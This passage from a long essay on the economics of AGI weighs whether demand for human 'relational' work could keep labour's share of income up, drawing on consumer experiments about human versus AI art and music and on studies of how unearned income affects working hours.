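Other models produce different results. Comin and colleagues acknowledge that the economist Timo Boppart found income and price effects to be about equally important in the United States, and they attribute part of the difference from their own result to his assumptions about how demand responds to prices. *Structural Change at a Disaggregated Level* separates service industries with fast productivity growth from other service industries. Its model can then explain, without income effects, why services became both more expensive and more plentiful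 relative to goods in the postwar United States.

A bigger problem for Imas is that services include industries outside the relational sector, such as banking and telecommunications, where few customers care about meeting a person. In the decades the data cover, most services needed people because machines could not do the work. The estimates therefore show that richer people buy more services, but not whether they would still want a human to provide them if a machine could.

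The data do support Imas's claim that the shift towards services doesn't fade as people get richer. Comin and colleagues object that Stone-Geary preferences, the kind the invented household has, make the shift level off too soon. In their data, the ratio of spending on services to spending on manufactured goods keeps rising with income at a steady rate. The table compares the invented household with a second one that follows this pattern. The second household's ratio of relational to commodity spending rises by a factor of about 2.15 each time its income rises tenfold.

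| Income | Relational share, first household | Relational share, second household |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 1,000 | 48% | 48% |
| 10,000 | 49.8% | 67% |
| 100,000 | just under 50% | 81% |

The households spend the same shares at incomes of 100 and 1,000, but very different shares at 100,000. No country in the data has become a thousand times richer, so the long-run prediction depends heavily on which pattern continues.

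Imas also compares rich and poor households. In a 2022 US government survey, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the ratio was larger for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. By Imas's account, Joachim Hubmer's *The Race Between Preferences and Technology* finds that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on labour-intensive goods and services. This supports his argument better than the spending ratios do, but a product can take a lot of labour without its buyers caring whether people made it. Hand-picked fruit, for example, may be labour-intensive only because nobody has built a good enough picking machine.

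### What Imas does not claim

Imas claims that jobs and spending will move to the relational sector, and that this sector will be large enough to keep the labour share well above zero. He does not claim that the labour share will rise, or even stay where it is, and he adds that land, energy and compute may also take a lot of income. He limits the argument to rich countries, and worries about poorer countries that depend on selling commodities to rich ones.

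The labour share can fall a lot even if the relational sector is large. Suppose everyone spends 48% of their income on relational services, the workers who provide them receive 60% of the price, and the rest pays for premises, equipment and profit. If nobody works in commodity production, the labour share is about 29%, roughly half its present level. These workers could still be very well paid. If they sell as many hours as before while spending on their services rises sixteenfold, an hour's pay buys sixteen times as many commodities.

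According to Imas, Adam Ozimek, Séb Krier and Philip Trammell had already made versions of the argument. Krier expects provenance, meaning who made a thing and how, to stay scarce when everything else is plentiful. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, has explored a future in which human labour is a luxury. He criticises standard economic models for lumping different goods together and assuming that rich and poor people divide their spending in the same proportions.

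Imas adds a reason why demand for human work might be hard to satisfy. He thinks people want things partly because others want them and can't have them, and his experiments suggest that AI's involvement makes an artwork feel less exclusive. People who want more than their neighbours have will keep wanting more as their neighbours get richer. But people can also compete for beachfront land or rare minerals, so a taste for exclusivity does not guarantee that the money goes to workers.

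### New products

Trammell's main objection is that technology creates new things to buy as well as making existing ones cheaper. In a 2026 discussion with Imas, published by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, he asks what a Mongolian of the distant past might have predicted about automation. The Mongolian might have expected people to have all the yurts, yogurt and horse transport they wanted and to spend the rest of their money on singers. But people invented many other things to buy, and singers still receive a negligible share of spending.

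The first invented household would behave the same way if new products kept raising the amount it spends before buying relational services. If this amount rises from 40 to 400 as the household's income rises from 100 to 1,000, the relational share stays at 30%. If the amount rises to 800 instead, the share falls to 10%.

Trammell concludes that how today's billionaires spend may be a poor guide to how ordinary people will spend when they are much richer. In the comments under Imas's essay, he says that the rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performance and craft since the Dark Ages. People are now hundreds of times richer, yet almost none of their spending goes to performers. Comparing rich and poor people in the same year misses the effect of new products, because both groups choose from the same products.

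Imas replies that performers are too narrow a category. A doctor talks to patients, but also fills in insurance forms and calls drug companies. If AI takes over the paperwork and patients still pay extra for a human to explain the diagnosis and support them, the doctor's job belongs to the relational sector. Trammell accepts that if medicine and coffee count as partly relational, the sector's share may have risen a lot over time.

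Imas also argues that today's rich are better evidence than the medieval rich, because they buy human services even though they could buy mass-produced alternatives. This is less convincing, because they can't yet buy whatever AI goes on to invent. In the discussion with Patel, Imas accepts that the labour share would go to zero if new automated products appeared fast enough and new human services did not.

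The broad definition makes the sector hard to measure. Imas says that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million people in the United States, but this includes many whose tasks customers would happily leave to a machine. He told Patel that the data needed to separate these workers from the rest do not exist. To collect such data, he would ask people how much they would pay for a fully automated service, and how much for the same service with a person doing one of the tasks.

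Even with an enormous number of robots, most spending could still go to other people if people tire quickly enough of what robots make. Patel points out that the number of transistors in the world has grown at least a trillionfold while computing's share of the economy has shrunk, a finding he attributes to the economist Chad Jones. But he also says that an Nvidia H100 chip costs more to rent now than three years ago, because better AI has given it more valuable uses. Trammell expects spending on human services to stay small, but grants that it could go either way.

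### Can compute replace the human touch?

Restrepo thinks enough compute can make up for a missing human touch. He asks whether anyone would keep sick children from an AI that was far better at diagnosis and treatment just because it lacked that touch.

His argument can hold even if patients value human contact for its own sake. Suppose a patient values an hour of a human therapist's advice at $60 and the presence of a real person at another $40. If an AI's advice is also worth $60 and both cost the same, the patient will choose the therapist. But if more compute makes the AI's advice worth $120, the patient will choose the AI, despite still missing the human company.

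But the patient may be able to get advice from the AI and company from a person. Together these are worth $160 to the patient, who may be willing to pay for both. Similarly, parents could let an AI treat their child and still want a nurse to sit by the bed. Restrepo's example shows that people would not give up good treatment for human contact, but it doesn't show that they would stop paying for human contact once they had good treatment. Imas's case is strongest for services that people want alongside what AI provides, and weaker where human contact has mostly been a sign of quality, as it may be with financial advice.

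Restrepo thinks hospitality, live performance and entertainment could remain human work, but only as supplementary work with capped pay. Imas's case for a labour share well above zero depends on relational work being a bottleneck that compute can never remove. Buyers would have to keep paying more for an hour of a person's time as the economy grew, so a fixed value on human company, however high, would not be enough.

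### Many workers and few rich buyers

A Financial Times column, reprinted in The Irish Times in 2026, accepts that richer people buy more labour-intensive things but warns that the gains from automation may go to a small group. Many people could then end up competing to please that group. Several readers of Imas's essay raised the same worry.

Consider a town of 100 people who earned 100 units each before AI and share the first household's tastes. AI raises the town's total income to 100,000. One resident owns all the AI, and the other 99 live by selling relational services, keeping the full price. Patel notes that people who serve one another cannot form a closed economy, because they also buy automated goods and that money flows out to the owner. The workers' income therefore depends on how much the owner spends on them:

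| Owner's spending on relational services | Total pay of the workers | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|
| 25,980 | 48,000 | 485 |
| 10,000 | 16,040 | 162 |
| 5,000 | 6,040 | 61 |

In the top row, the owner has the same tastes as everyone else, and the workers become almost five times richer than they were before AI. In the bottom row, the owner spends about 5% of a much larger income on people and reinvests the rest in machines. The workers end up poorer than before, although the town is ten times richer. Each unit the owner stops spending on people lowers the workers' income by two units, because they also have less to spend on one another.

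The owner might spend little because a day has only so many hours to enjoy other people's company. Imas acknowledges that limits on time still matter. Pay could fall further if the 99 workers can easily replace one another, because a single large buyer can then bargain it down, as the AI buyer could with the songwriters.

Trammell gives a longer-term reason why the bottom row may be more realistic. Some people always want more capital, perhaps because they want political influence or hope to explore the universe. They save more than people who prefer to spend their money on human services. Suppose two people each start with 100 units of wealth that earns 10% a year. One spends the returns on human services and the other reinvests them. After 50 years, the saver has about 11,700 and the spender still has 100, which is less than 1% of their combined wealth. Patel adds that Mark Zuckerberg pays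 dancers and martial arts instructors but keeps most of his wealth invested in Meta.

Imas answers that rich people have usually wanted other people's admiration and have ended up building libraries and buying things. He also expects returns on capital to fall once people have enough of what machines make, which would give the rich less reason to save. Trammell replies that large fortunes have broken up in the past because heirs squandered them or foundations spent them. Longer lives, or trusts designed to keep accumulating, could prevent that. Patel thinks even a few people who care only about accumulating wealth could eventually shape most of what the economy produces.

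The argument assumes that the buyers are people. When Patel asks about AI systems that make decisions for their own benefit, Imas says he sees no reason to expect them to prefer dealing with humans. If such systems came to own much of the wealth, people's preference for dealing with other people would affect only the wealth that people still controlled.

Buyers who prefer human work also need to be able to identify it. The Irish Times column points out that people value human-made art and writing more highly but often can't tell it from AI work, so cheap imitations could undercut artisans even where demand for human work is strong. Some illustrators now film themselves drawing to show customers that the work is theirs. Nurses and live musicians have less need to prove they are human, at least while robots don't look human.

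## Whether people prefer human art, care and company

Buyers may pay extra for human work because they think people do it better, value the effort behind it, want something that others can't have, or want to be known by another person. A preference based on quality disappears once machines catch up, but one based on effort or scarcity can survive as long as machines can't convincingly supply those. Most of the experiments concern art, music and writing, so they are better evidence about quality, effort and scarcity than about care and company.

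### What exclusivity adds

In *Superiority Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (2023), Imas and Madarasz tested whether people want something more when others can't have it. They recruited 118 people from a university pool, in groups of four, six or eight, and paid each $15 for an unrelated task. Participants could then buy a T-shirt made for the laboratory. Each wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter drew a price between $1 and $15 at random. Anyone who had bid more than the drawn price bought a shirt at that price. People had a reason to bid honestly because their bid determined whether they bought a shirt but not what they paid for it.

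In half of the sessions, the experimenter first rolled a die to exclude one person in four, two in six or three in eight from bidding. The median bid in these sessions was $5, compared with $2.50 when everyone could bid, and the average bid was $1.69 higher.

In Imas and Madarasz's explanation of the result, a buyer bids what the shirt is worth to her, plus a fraction *α* of how much more it would be worth to the person who most wants one but can't get it. If *α* is 0.5, a buyer who values the shirt at $4 and expects that person to value it at $10 bids $7.

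In a second experiment, with 274 people, the experimenter auctioned a single shirt. Excluding people at random raised the average bid from about $1.12 to $1.90, although fewer competitors would normally mean lower bids. When the experimenter instead excluded the people who wanted the shirt least, most of the increase disappeared. This supports the explanation, because a buyer gains little satisfaction from owning something that the excluded people did not want.

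The T-shirt didn't have to be made by a person, and a company selling machine-made goods can also turn customers away. In the model, any seller with enough potential buyers earns more by refusing some of them at random. Exclusivity helps human workers only if buyers find it more convincing in human work than in machine work.

Graelin Mandel and Imas found evidence that people prefer human art. By Imas's account, participants bid for physical art prints described as having different amounts of AI involvement. They valued a human-made print 44% more when it was the only copy than when it was one of many, but an AI-generated print only 21% more. If common prints sold for $50 and $40 respectively (invented prices), exclusive ones would sell for $72 and about $48, so the human artist's advantage would grow from $10 to about $24. Imas thinks people assume anything made with AI can always be made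 again, however few copies the seller promises. The Irish Times reports that, in what appears to be the same experiment, even "trace amounts" of AI involvement substantially reduced what people would pay.

The art market has found ways to make AI art scarce too. Christie's raised $728,784 at a 2025 auction of AI art. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) describes the presentation as surprisingly traditional. But few collectors seem interested so far. In a survey summarised by the law firm Holland & Knight (2026), only 15% of galleries said collectors had asked them about AI art, and those who asked often didn't buy.

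The desire for exclusive goods is also a doubtful basis for mass employment, because some of their value comes from other people not having them. If every household had a handmade table, owning one would no longer set anyone apart, though owning one by a particular maker still might.

### The same work with a different label

To separate quality from origin, researchers give people identical work and change only what they say about who made it. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, did this with 654 Americans and a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of Jason Brown. Half the participants were led to believe that Brown had written it, and the other half learned that ChatGPT had. After reading half the story, participants said how much of a 50-cent bonus they would give up, and how many minutes they would spend transcribing text, to read the ending. As with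 the T-shirts, a randomly drawn price gave their answers real consequences.

Readers who knew that AI had written the story rated it 0.28 standard deviations lower, with the largest drops for authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. But they would pay only 0.2 cents less for the ending, compared with an average offer of about 18 cents, and work about two seconds less for it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Nearly 37% of participants said they would pay more for human writing, but even in this group the AI label made no significant difference to what they offered.

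Abel and Johnson's result is a reason to be cautious about surveys. *Struggle Premium* (2026) reports that 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human creative work, and attributes the premium to the effort people perceive in it. Abel and Johnson's participants, by contrast, had real money at stake, but very little of it, and anyone halfway through a story has a reason to finish it whoever wrote it. People might care more about who made a picture they will hang for years, as the bids for prints suggest.

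Music produces a similar gap between what people say and how they respond. The University of Dayton's *Listeners say they hate AI music — until they press play* (2026) describes research in which 88% of consumers said they preferred human-made music. Within a minute of listening, they rated an AI-generated song just as highly as when its label said a human had made it. They were still 15–25% less willing to endorse AI music, for example by sharing it. People may privately enjoy music that they don't want others to associate with them.

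Knowing that a song is AI-generated sometimes changes what people will pay for it. *Consumers Prefer AI Music Until They're Told It's AI* (Friedrichsen, Schwarz and Clement, 2026) describes an experiment that varied whether songs were AI-generated and whether listeners knew. The same researchers' working paper, *When Music is Made by AI*, reports a sample of 1,248 German-speaking participants. Listeners said they were more likely to replay the AI songs than the human ones. Telling them that a song was AI-generated made them less willing to replay or pay for it, mainly among those listening to pop. In an earlier experiment with 425 participants and only electronic dance music, disclosure did not lower ratings. Dance-music listeners may care less about who made a track, or may already expect machines to be involved.

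A label can also affect the experience itself. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Listeners engage less deeply with music labeled as AI*, the psychologists Sarah Wu and Kevin Holmes found that people imagined less of a story while listening to music they thought AI had composed, even when a person had composed it. The music was the same, so its quality cannot explain the difference.

The results also depend on how researchers ask. *Comparative Designs Reveal Preferences for Human-Generated Rather Than AI-Generated art* (2025) reports one experiment in which 250 people rated works on a scale and another in which 102 people chose between two works. The choices showed a preference for human art that did not reliably appear in the ratings. Shoppers can usually compare products, so studies that show one work at a time may understate the preference.

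### Whether people can tell

In late 2024, the blog Astral Codex Ten posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a person had made. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) analysed the 11,123 participants' answers in *Beauty Is Human*. The median participant got 60% right, when guessing would give 50%. The two pictures people most often named as their favourite were both AI-generated.

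People tended to assume that a person had made their favourite picture. They judged their favourite to be human-made 76.6% of the time, while other participants judged the same pictures to be human-made 54.6% of the time. The gap appeared for all 50 pictures, including the AI-generated ones. Even among the participants most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-generated favourite, not far below the 52% expected from random choice.

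People may enjoy a picture more because they believe someone made it, or they may conclude that someone made it because it moved them. Chen and colleagues cannot fully separate these two explanations. However, they found the same pattern in an earlier experiment in which 230 people rated poems before guessing who wrote them, so the order of the questions is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Those readers also rated the AI poems higher on average.

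The participants were readers of one blog, who may know more about AI than most people. The AI pictures came from people who make AI art, and may have been better than what a casual user would get. Even so, the test did not support a preference for human art based on quality, and the image generators it used are now two years old. People may still prefer art because a human made it, but they can act on that preference only if they know who or what made it.

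### Care and company

Being known by another person matters little when someone buys a print from a stranger, but it may be most of what a lonely person wants from a visitor. The closest evidence from art is about the reverse, where the audience gets to know the artist. *The Psychology of Artistic Authenticity* (Dillion, Hester and colleagues, 2026) reports six studies in which art seemed more authentic when it appeared to reveal its creator's experiences, emotions and intentions. A reader can feel this connection to a novelist who has never heard of her, but a patient wants the nurse to know her.

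Personal messages come closer to care. In research described by The Irish Times, people formed much worse impressions of the sender when they learned that AI had written a message, but suspected nothing if nobody told them. AI may find better words for a condolence letter than a friend would, but the recipient also values the letter as a sign that the friend spent time thinking about her, and she loses that sign when she learns that a machine wrote it in two seconds.

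Columbia Business School's *Why AI Art Leaves Us Unimpressed* describes studies in which viewers felt less empathy for survivors of natural disasters if they thought AI had made the artwork showing the survivors. In some cases they were also less likely to donate. This suggests that a human source can matter most when the subject is another person's feelings, although the viewers were not receiving care themselves.

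None of these experiments put anyone in the care of an AI. Reading a labelled message takes a minute, while therapy can last for months, and a patient may get used to an AI or tire of it in that time. A trial that compares a chatbot with a waiting list can show that the chatbot is better than nothing, which matters a great deal to people who can't get a therapist, but it can't show that patients would choose the chatbot over a therapist. Even a trial that found equal recovery with both wouldn't establish which one patients prefer, since some might still pay to see a person.

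Loneliness is even harder to study. Someone who talks to an AI companion for an hour each evening may feel better every night but be lonelier after a year if they used to spend that hour with friends, but a person with nobody to call would not lose anything this way. Lonely people may also be more likely to seek out a companion, so finding that heavy users are lonelier would not show that the companion caused it. To measure the effect, researchers would have to assign companions at random and follow people for long enough to see whether their friendships change.

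An AI can provide some of what people mean by being known. It may remember every conversation with a patient, while a nurse with forty patients forgets. But the nurse has limited time and chose to spend some of it with this patient. Whether an AI's attention can mean as much depends partly on whether people believe the AI is someone who can care about them. In research reviewed by Chen and colleagues, people attribute experience and intention more to humans than to machines, but those beliefs could change as people spend more time with AI.

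Starbucks's decision to hire more baristas, which Imas cites as evidence, is hard to interpret for similar reasons. A handwritten note on a cup looks like a small sign of attention, but extra staff also shorten queues, keep tables clean and correct wrong orders, which customers would appreciate even if they disliked small talk. A cleaner test would give some cafes extra baristas at the counter and others the same number out of sight, then compare sales. If both groups did equally well, customers would be paying for faster service, which better machines might provide.

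### When the AI version is better or cheaper

Label experiments hold quality constant, and most don't ask people to choose between products at different prices. In practice the AI version may be far cheaper, and people can buy it while sincerely preferring human work. The most that an artist can charge someone who wants only one print is

*price of the AI print + value of the human print − value of the AI print*,

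as long as the AI print is worth at least its price. Here is what that means for a buyer who values a human-made print at $60 (all the figures are invented):

| Value of the AI print to the buyer | Price of the AI print | Most the artist can charge |
|---|---|---|
| $45 | $40 | $55 |
| $45 | $2 | $17 |
| $55 | $2 | $7 |
| $70 | $2 | nothing |

In the first three rows, the buyer prefers human work at equal prices. But if the artist needs $50 to cover her time and materials, she can sell only in the first row. In the last row, the AI print is so much better that the buyer would rather pay for it than take the human one for free.

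A richer buyer might value both prints five times as much, the AI print at $225 and the human one at $300. If the AI print sells for $2, the artist could charge this buyer up to $77. Rising incomes could therefore save the artist's business, provided that AI prints don't improve even faster. She may also keep her customers if they have room for both prints, just as a patient could take medical advice from an AI and still want a nurse's company.

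Amir Goldberg and his co-author Lam studied how generative AI affects a market for creative goods. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, they concluded that AI output substitutes for human work, but that its benefits to consumers and the market are a reason not to ban it. Freelance writers and translators similarly lost work after ChatGPT's release. But buyers of stock images and routine text probably care little who made them, so these markets are a weak guide to demand for portraits or wedding speeches.

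Some artists have built a career on openly AI-generated work. The R&B singer Xania Monet is an avatar created by the Mississippi poet Telisha Jones, who uses the AI song generator Suno to set her words to music. Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* (2026) reports that Monet has reached the Billboard charts and signed a multimillion-dollar record deal. Listeners may still be responding to a person, since Jones writes the words. The singers, musicians and producers she might have hired lose work.

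On streaming services, human musicians can lose income even if no listener would pay for AI music. Subscribers pay the same fee whatever they play, and the platforms divide the money by share of streams. Friedrichsen and colleagues put streaming revenue at $20.4 billion in 2024, with 70% going to artists and their labels. At that rate, each 1% of streams that moves to AI songs diverts about $143 million a year, whether those streams go to a few hits or to many rarely played songs. Someone who leaves an AI playlist on in the background unintentionally takes money from the human musicians she prefers.

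### Proving that a person made it

Buyers who can't identify human work will not pay the full premium for it. A potter might need $25 for a handmade mug, while customers would pay $30 for a handmade mug and $10 for a machine-made one. If a third of the mugs sold as handmade are fakes and customers can't tell which, a mug is worth about $23 to them on average. That is less than the potter needs, so the potter stops selling, the share of fakes rises, and the price falls towards $10. A certificate that customers trusted would restore the price to $30, and would be worth buying if it cost the potter less than $5 a mug.

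A seller's claim that a person made something is weak evidence. To pass off a GPT-4 story as Jason Brown's, Abel and Johnson only had to show participants a short biography of him and say that the story was representative of his writing. The people who would gain most from such deception are the least likely to label their work honestly.

Governments can require labels, but the EU's AI Act does not require them for every use of AI, as Friedrichsen and colleagues explain. A musician can have AI write the lyrics or the backing track without disclosing it, as long as a person oversees the whole process. Partial labelling could mislead people into assuming that anything without a label is entirely human. Stricter rules could penalise artists for minor uses of AI. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* found that people marked down work with an AI label even when AI had only assisted a human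 artist. A painter who disclosed using AI to plan a background could lose as much as one who disclosed that AI had painted the whole picture.

Platforms can check for themselves whether work is AI-generated. The streaming service Deezer tags AI-generated tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, according to BusinessWorld. It was receiving more than 50,000 such tracks a day, about a third of all uploads. In Deezer's survey, 73% of respondents wanted to know when the service recommended an AI track, but only 40% said they would skip AI songs entirely. PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* reports that Pinterest now lets users filter AI images in categories such as beauty and home décor. These tools depend on detection, which is better developed for some media than others. The computer scientist Ben Zhao has built a tool to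 identify AI songs, but detectors for writing remain unreliable.

Certifiers can avoid the detection problem by checking how someone worked instead of what they produced. An inspector could visit a pottery or compare a novelist's drafts. Imas expects "provenance certifiers" to become an occupation, which would create some human jobs. But inspecting a cheap mug costs about as much as inspecting an expensive table, so certification suits expensive goods better. Drafts and videos of an artist at work will also stop being useful evidence if AI can fake them convincingly.

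A live audience can see that the performer is human without needing a certificate, but can't see who wrote the song. Concerts create more work for musicians than recordings do, because musicians have to play at every concert, while a recording can be copied without them. People can also see that a carer is human when they receive care in person, but not when they receive it at a distance. Clients who exchange text messages with a therapist can't tell whether the therapist wrote the replies, and may need to meet her occasionally to be sure of getting the human attention they are paying for.

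## How much people would work if they did not need to

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the richer countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century. People might then work three hours a day, or fifteen hours a week. He thought growth would eventually satisfy people's absolute needs, the ones they feel whatever their neighbours have, and that they would then prefer to spend their energy on things other than earning money.

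Keynes predicted a fifteen-hour work week because he expected most people to need some work to be content, not because he thought production would require it. He wanted to share the remaining work as widely as possible. His forecast therefore depended on what people want as well as on how much they can produce. According to *Labor's Paradise Lost*, a 2012 Project Syndicate commentary, developed countries were about as rich as he had expected, but people with jobs still worked about 40 hours a week.

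### Pay, income and time off

Higher pay has two opposite effects on how much people work. People give up more money for each hour they take off, which encourages them to work more (the substitution effect). They are also richer, so they can afford to work less (the income effect). Money that people receive without working, such as a dividend or a lottery prize, has only the income effect.

Suppose a bookkeeper has 80 hours a week to divide between work and leisure. She chooses her hours so that the money she spends equals her hours off multiplied by her hourly pay. This gives

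*hours worked = 40 − unearned income / (2 × hourly pay)*,

or zero if the result is negative.

| Hourly pay | Unearned income a week | Hours worked | Hours off | Weekly spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | $0 | 40 | 40 | $800 |
| $40 | $0 | 40 | 40 | $1,600 |
| $20 | $400 | 30 | 50 | $1,000 |
| $10 | $400 | 20 | 60 | $600 |
| $20 | $1,600 | 0 | 80 | $1,600 |

When her pay doubles, the two effects cancel and she works as much as before. An unearned $400 a week cuts her hours to 30. If her pay then halves, she works only 20 hours, because each hour off costs her less in lost pay and she still has the $400. With that income, her reservation wage, the lowest pay at which she will take a job, is just above $5 an hour. Without the $400, she would work 40 hours even at $5.

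### Why Keynes's fifteen-hour week did not arrive

Over the long run, the income effect has been slightly stronger than the substitution effect. *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future* (Boppart and Krusell, 2020) reports that hours worked have fallen by a little under 0.5% a year across countries, which roughly halves them in 150 years. At that rate, a 40-hour week would take more than 200 years to shrink to 15 hours. The United States is an exception, with no downward trend since the Second World War.

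Some of the extra free time has come at the beginning and end of working life. *How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) draws on surveys from 160 countries with 97% of the world's population. Their research paper, *Global Working Hours*, shows that teenagers and people over 60 work less in richer countries, because more of them are at school or have a public pension. Among people aged 20 to 59, men's hours fall as middle-income countries get richer, but more women take paid jobs. As a result, hours per adult are only weakly related to national income. The surveys leave out unpaid work at home, so some of the rise in women's paid hours may have replaced housework rather than leisure.

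Project Syndicate's commentary attributes the long working week to inequality, arguing that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after the 1980s. That may explain why people on stagnant pay didn't cut their hours, but not why many of the well-off still work full weeks. Another possible explanation is the desire to feel superior to other people, which Keynes's essay distinguishes from absolute needs. He wrote that this desire may be insatiable, much like the taste for exclusivity that Imas describes. New products also give people reasons to keep earning, as Trammell's example of the Mongolian suggests.

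Gethin and Saez emphasise policies such as labour law, taxes, schooling and pensions, which all affect how much people work. An individual employee can rarely choose a fifteen-hour week if the employer organises jobs around forty hours.

Keynes's failed prediction of a fifteen-hour week is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Over the past century, productivity growth mostly raised pay, so people could afford more time off but gave up more income for each hour they took. AGI could raise people's incomes through property or public payments while their pay stagnates or falls. The substitution effect would then no longer keep working hours up, and a fifteen-hour week could arrive much sooner, at least for people with enough unearned income.

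### What people do with money they did not earn

Lotteries provide good evidence on how unearned income affects work because chance decides who wins. *How Americans Respond to Idiosyncratic and Exogenous Changes in Household Wealth* (Golosov, Graber and colleagues, 2023) used tax records to study about 90,000 working-age Americans who won at least $30,000. For each extra dollar a year that a prize would provide if spread over the rest of the winner's life, households earned about 50 cents less. Richer households cut back more. For every $100 won, households in the top quarter by income earned $3.10 less a year, compared with $1.30 less in the bottom quarter.

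Swedish lottery winners cut back on work less than American winners did. In *The Effect of Wealth on Individual and Household Labor Supply* (2017), Cesarini, Lindqvist and colleagues found that a prize of about $140,000 reduced the winner's working week by 1.3 hours, or 4%. For every $100 won, Swedish winners earned about $1.10 less a year, compared with an average of $2.30 for American households. Including spouses raises the Swedish figure by about a quarter, which is still well below the American one. Taxes, pensions and customs may explain some of the difference, so neither country's figure is a safe guide to how people everywhere would respond.

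Most of these winners still needed to earn money. The median American prize was $68,000 before tax, and only about a tenth of the wins added more than $200,000 to a person's wealth. The studies are therefore better evidence about people who receive some extra income than about people who never need to work again.

Guaranteed-income trials pay people regularly, whether or not they work. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues compared two groups of people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes in Texas and Illinois. For three years, 1,000 people received $1,000 a month and 2,000 received $50 a month. The larger payment raised recipients' household income by about 40%. It reduced their working week by one to two hours and the share who had a job by 3.9 percentage points. Their partners cut their hours by a similar amount.

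Vivalt and colleagues also describe several smaller programmes:

| Programme | Payment | Effect on work |
|---|---|---|
| Baby's First Years, four US cities | $333 a month for six years | None found on mothers' employment |
| Chelsea, Massachusetts | $400 a month for nine months | No significant effect on employment or hours |
| Compton, California | About $450 a month for two years | Moderate fall in income apart from the payments |

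Reviews that average many trials find no reduction in work. In *Guaranteed Income Pilots*, Landry (2024) concludes that the payments did not appreciably discourage people from working. In *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, Corinth and Mayhew (2026) found 30 randomised American trials with published employment results. On average, the payments raised the share of people in work by 0.8 percentage points. But only four of the trials paid 500 people or more. In a trial that pays 100 people, a fall of four percentage points means four fewer people in work, which researchers can't easily distinguish from chance.

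Even the response in Texas and Illinois was smaller than the bookkeeper's would be. The extra money came to about $220 a week, which would lead her to work five and a half hours less at $20 an hour. One likely reason is that the payments were temporary. Someone who leaves a career for three years may struggle to return, and participants took more steps to look for work in the final year. Many also couldn't adjust their hours freely. When the study began, 44% of those with jobs said they would prefer to work more or fewer hours.

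A permanent income for everyone could reduce work by more than these studies suggest. A lottery winner who takes Wednesdays off may find that all her friends are at work. If they had Wednesdays off too, she would enjoy the day more, and employers would have more reason to offer four-day jobs. She would also face less disapproval for working less. Studies in which only scattered individuals receive money cannot measure these effects.

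### Do people want more leisure?

Participants in the Texas and Illinois trial gained an hour or two of free time a week and used most of it for leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare, exercise or self-improvement, which suggests that they valued free time for its own sake. Their wellbeing improved in the first year but then returned to the comparison group's level, despite the extra time and money.

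Unemployment is much worse for most people, but it is a poor test of leisure because unemployed people also lose income and status, and may spend their days applying for jobs they don't get. After the factory in the Austrian village of Marienthal closed, researchers who visited in the early 1930s found that residents borrowed fewer library books, although they had far more time to read.

In a 2014 study of German survey data, the economists Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb found that unemployed people became more satisfied with their lives when they retired. They still had no job, but other people no longer expected them to have one. If the stigma of unemployment had made them less satisfied, people without jobs might be happier in an economy where few others worked either. They could be miserable during the transition, while most of their neighbours still had jobs.

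Retirement is an imperfect guide to a life without work. Retired people can look back on a career, while a 20-year-old in an AI economy might never have one. Pension rules also influence when people retire. Cesarini and colleagues found no significant effect of lottery prizes on retirement, probably because the Swedish system steers most people to retire at 65.

Keynes dreaded the adjustment to life without the need to work. He thought evolution and habit had led people to strive rather than enjoy life, and he considered the idle rich of his day a discouraging example. He had no systematic evidence for this, and he hoped that people with more experience of wealth would use it better.

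### Purpose when nobody needs the work

Restrepo ends his paper on AGI with the worry that people may lose the recognition that work has given them and the sense that others would miss their efforts. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped today, but that in an AGI world "we would not be missed."

Without computers, the house-building town would lose half its output if half its people stopped working. With 9,700 units of compute, it would lose only about 38 of its 2,500 houses, or 1.5%. Its people would still earn more than they did before AI, so good pay does not remove Restrepo's worry.

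However, the people who value someone's work often know nothing about its effect on national output. A piano teacher's retirement does not visibly affect the economy today, but her pupils miss her. They could still miss her after AGI arrives if they wanted lessons from her in particular. Restrepo's argument applies most strongly to people who take pride in producing something society needs, such as food or medicine, and less to those whose work matters to a few people they know.

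In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the loss of paid jobs shallow redundancy, since people could still fill their time with useful activities such as exercise, study and raising children. With much more advanced technology, these activities could lose their practical purpose too, which he calls deep redundancy. A drug might keep people fit without exercise, and a robot might look after a child better than the parents could.

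He suggests several reasons why life could still be good. Pleasure and the appreciation of beauty don't depend on being useful. People can also give themselves artificial purposes, as golfers do. A machine could put the ball in the hole, but that would not help a golfer who wants to do it within the rules. Other purposes come from relationships. If a friend wants you to write a speech for her wedding, an AI can't fulfil that wish, however good its speech.

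Bostrom's examples answer part of Restrepo's worry, because people can have goals that machines cannot achieve for them. But nobody else needs a golfer's ball to go in the hole, so people who want to be needed would have to rely on relationships. Someone with few friends might find that harder than finding a job.

People who like their work may also keep doing it for very little money. If the bookkeeper valued her enjoyment of the job at $6 an hour, she would accept $6 an hour less than someone who felt neutral about it. With an unearned $400 a week, she might work for free. Such willingness would keep more people in work, but it would give employers less reason to pay well for enjoyable jobs. The briefing costs that Newman describes could keep her from being hired even at zero pay, though she could still keep accounts as a hobby or for a local club that liked having her.

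### Competition for free time

If people work less, musicians, actors and restaurants could gain customers who have more free time. But AI also supplies entertainment, and time spent on AI games and films is not available for concerts or friends. Suppose someone has 40 free hours a week and spends 10 of them on AI entertainment. If her free time grows to 60 hours, but AI entertainment improves so much that she spends 36 hours on it, her time for everything else falls from 30 hours to 24.

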